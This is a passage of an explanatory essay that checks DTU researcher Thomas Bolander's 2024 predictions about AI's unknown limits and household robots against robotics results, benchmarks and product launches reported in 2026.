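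Many everyday plans have no such checker. A program can verify a proof or a delivery van's route, but no program can confirm that a seating plan will keep two divorced relatives happy.

### Unknown limits and household robots

Bolander's position in March 2024 was compatible with much of this, partly because he made so few firm claims. He told DTU that "we don't really know its limitations" and that he thought this was "only the beginning". He compared AI to a Swiss Army knife that keeps getting new tools that people have to learn to use. When asked about the next five or ten years, he called the question slightly unfair because few people would have foreseen ChatGPT ten years earlier.

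Two and a half years later, his DTU colleague Søren Hauberg made a more specific version of the point about unknown limits in a promotional article, Computerworld's *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026). He explained that developers train a model on examples and hope that it finds the underlying patterns. He called this approach rather "håb-baseret" (hope-based), because we don't know whether the models capture the patterns we want them to. He wanted much more systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks. Rising test scores don't resolve his concern, because a model can do well on every test so far and still fail on a kind of case that nobody has tried.

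Bolander thought it might be only a matter of time before a household robot reached the market, but found it hard to say whether that would take five, ten or twenty years. Unlike a dishwasher, such a robot would also vacuum and cook. He said that robots may work well in limited areas, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that operating among people is much more complicated because the robot has to understand them and conform to human norms.

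In November 2026 a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to the company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). This was a proof of concept in a factory, which is much more like a warehouse than a kitchen. Even if a household robot had a 96% chance of completing each chore, and the chores were independent, its chance of completing 20 without a failure would be only 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

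In a more general test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let ordinary language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that mainly works with text, but nobody would trust a robot that fails this often with a task where a mistake could hurt someone.

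Both figures measure whether the robot completed a physical task. They don't measure whether it would lower its voice in a quiet ward or notice that somebody was on the phone. The hospital robot TUG lacked these social skills, and Bolander expected them to be the difficult part. He may have put too much weight on them. Language models have become quite good at explaining what people in a story know and what would be rude, while a body that can handle a wet plate is still hard to build. Bolander himself mentioned physical limits in his May 2026 article on humanoids, where he told readers to forget about getting Pepper to catch a table-tennis ball, although it has movable arms and fingers.

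Companies are launching household robots before either problem is solved. In September, Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) put the price of a humanoid cleaner at €26 an hour. The following month Tuesday Labs presented Voxel, a box-shaped robot for household chores that is only semi-autonomous (Eberhardt, 2026, *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel*). If reaching the market is all that counts, household robots have arrived well ahead of Bolander's shortest estimate. But his five-year estimate, which runs until March 2029, was for a robot that would vacuum, cook and get along with the people in the house.
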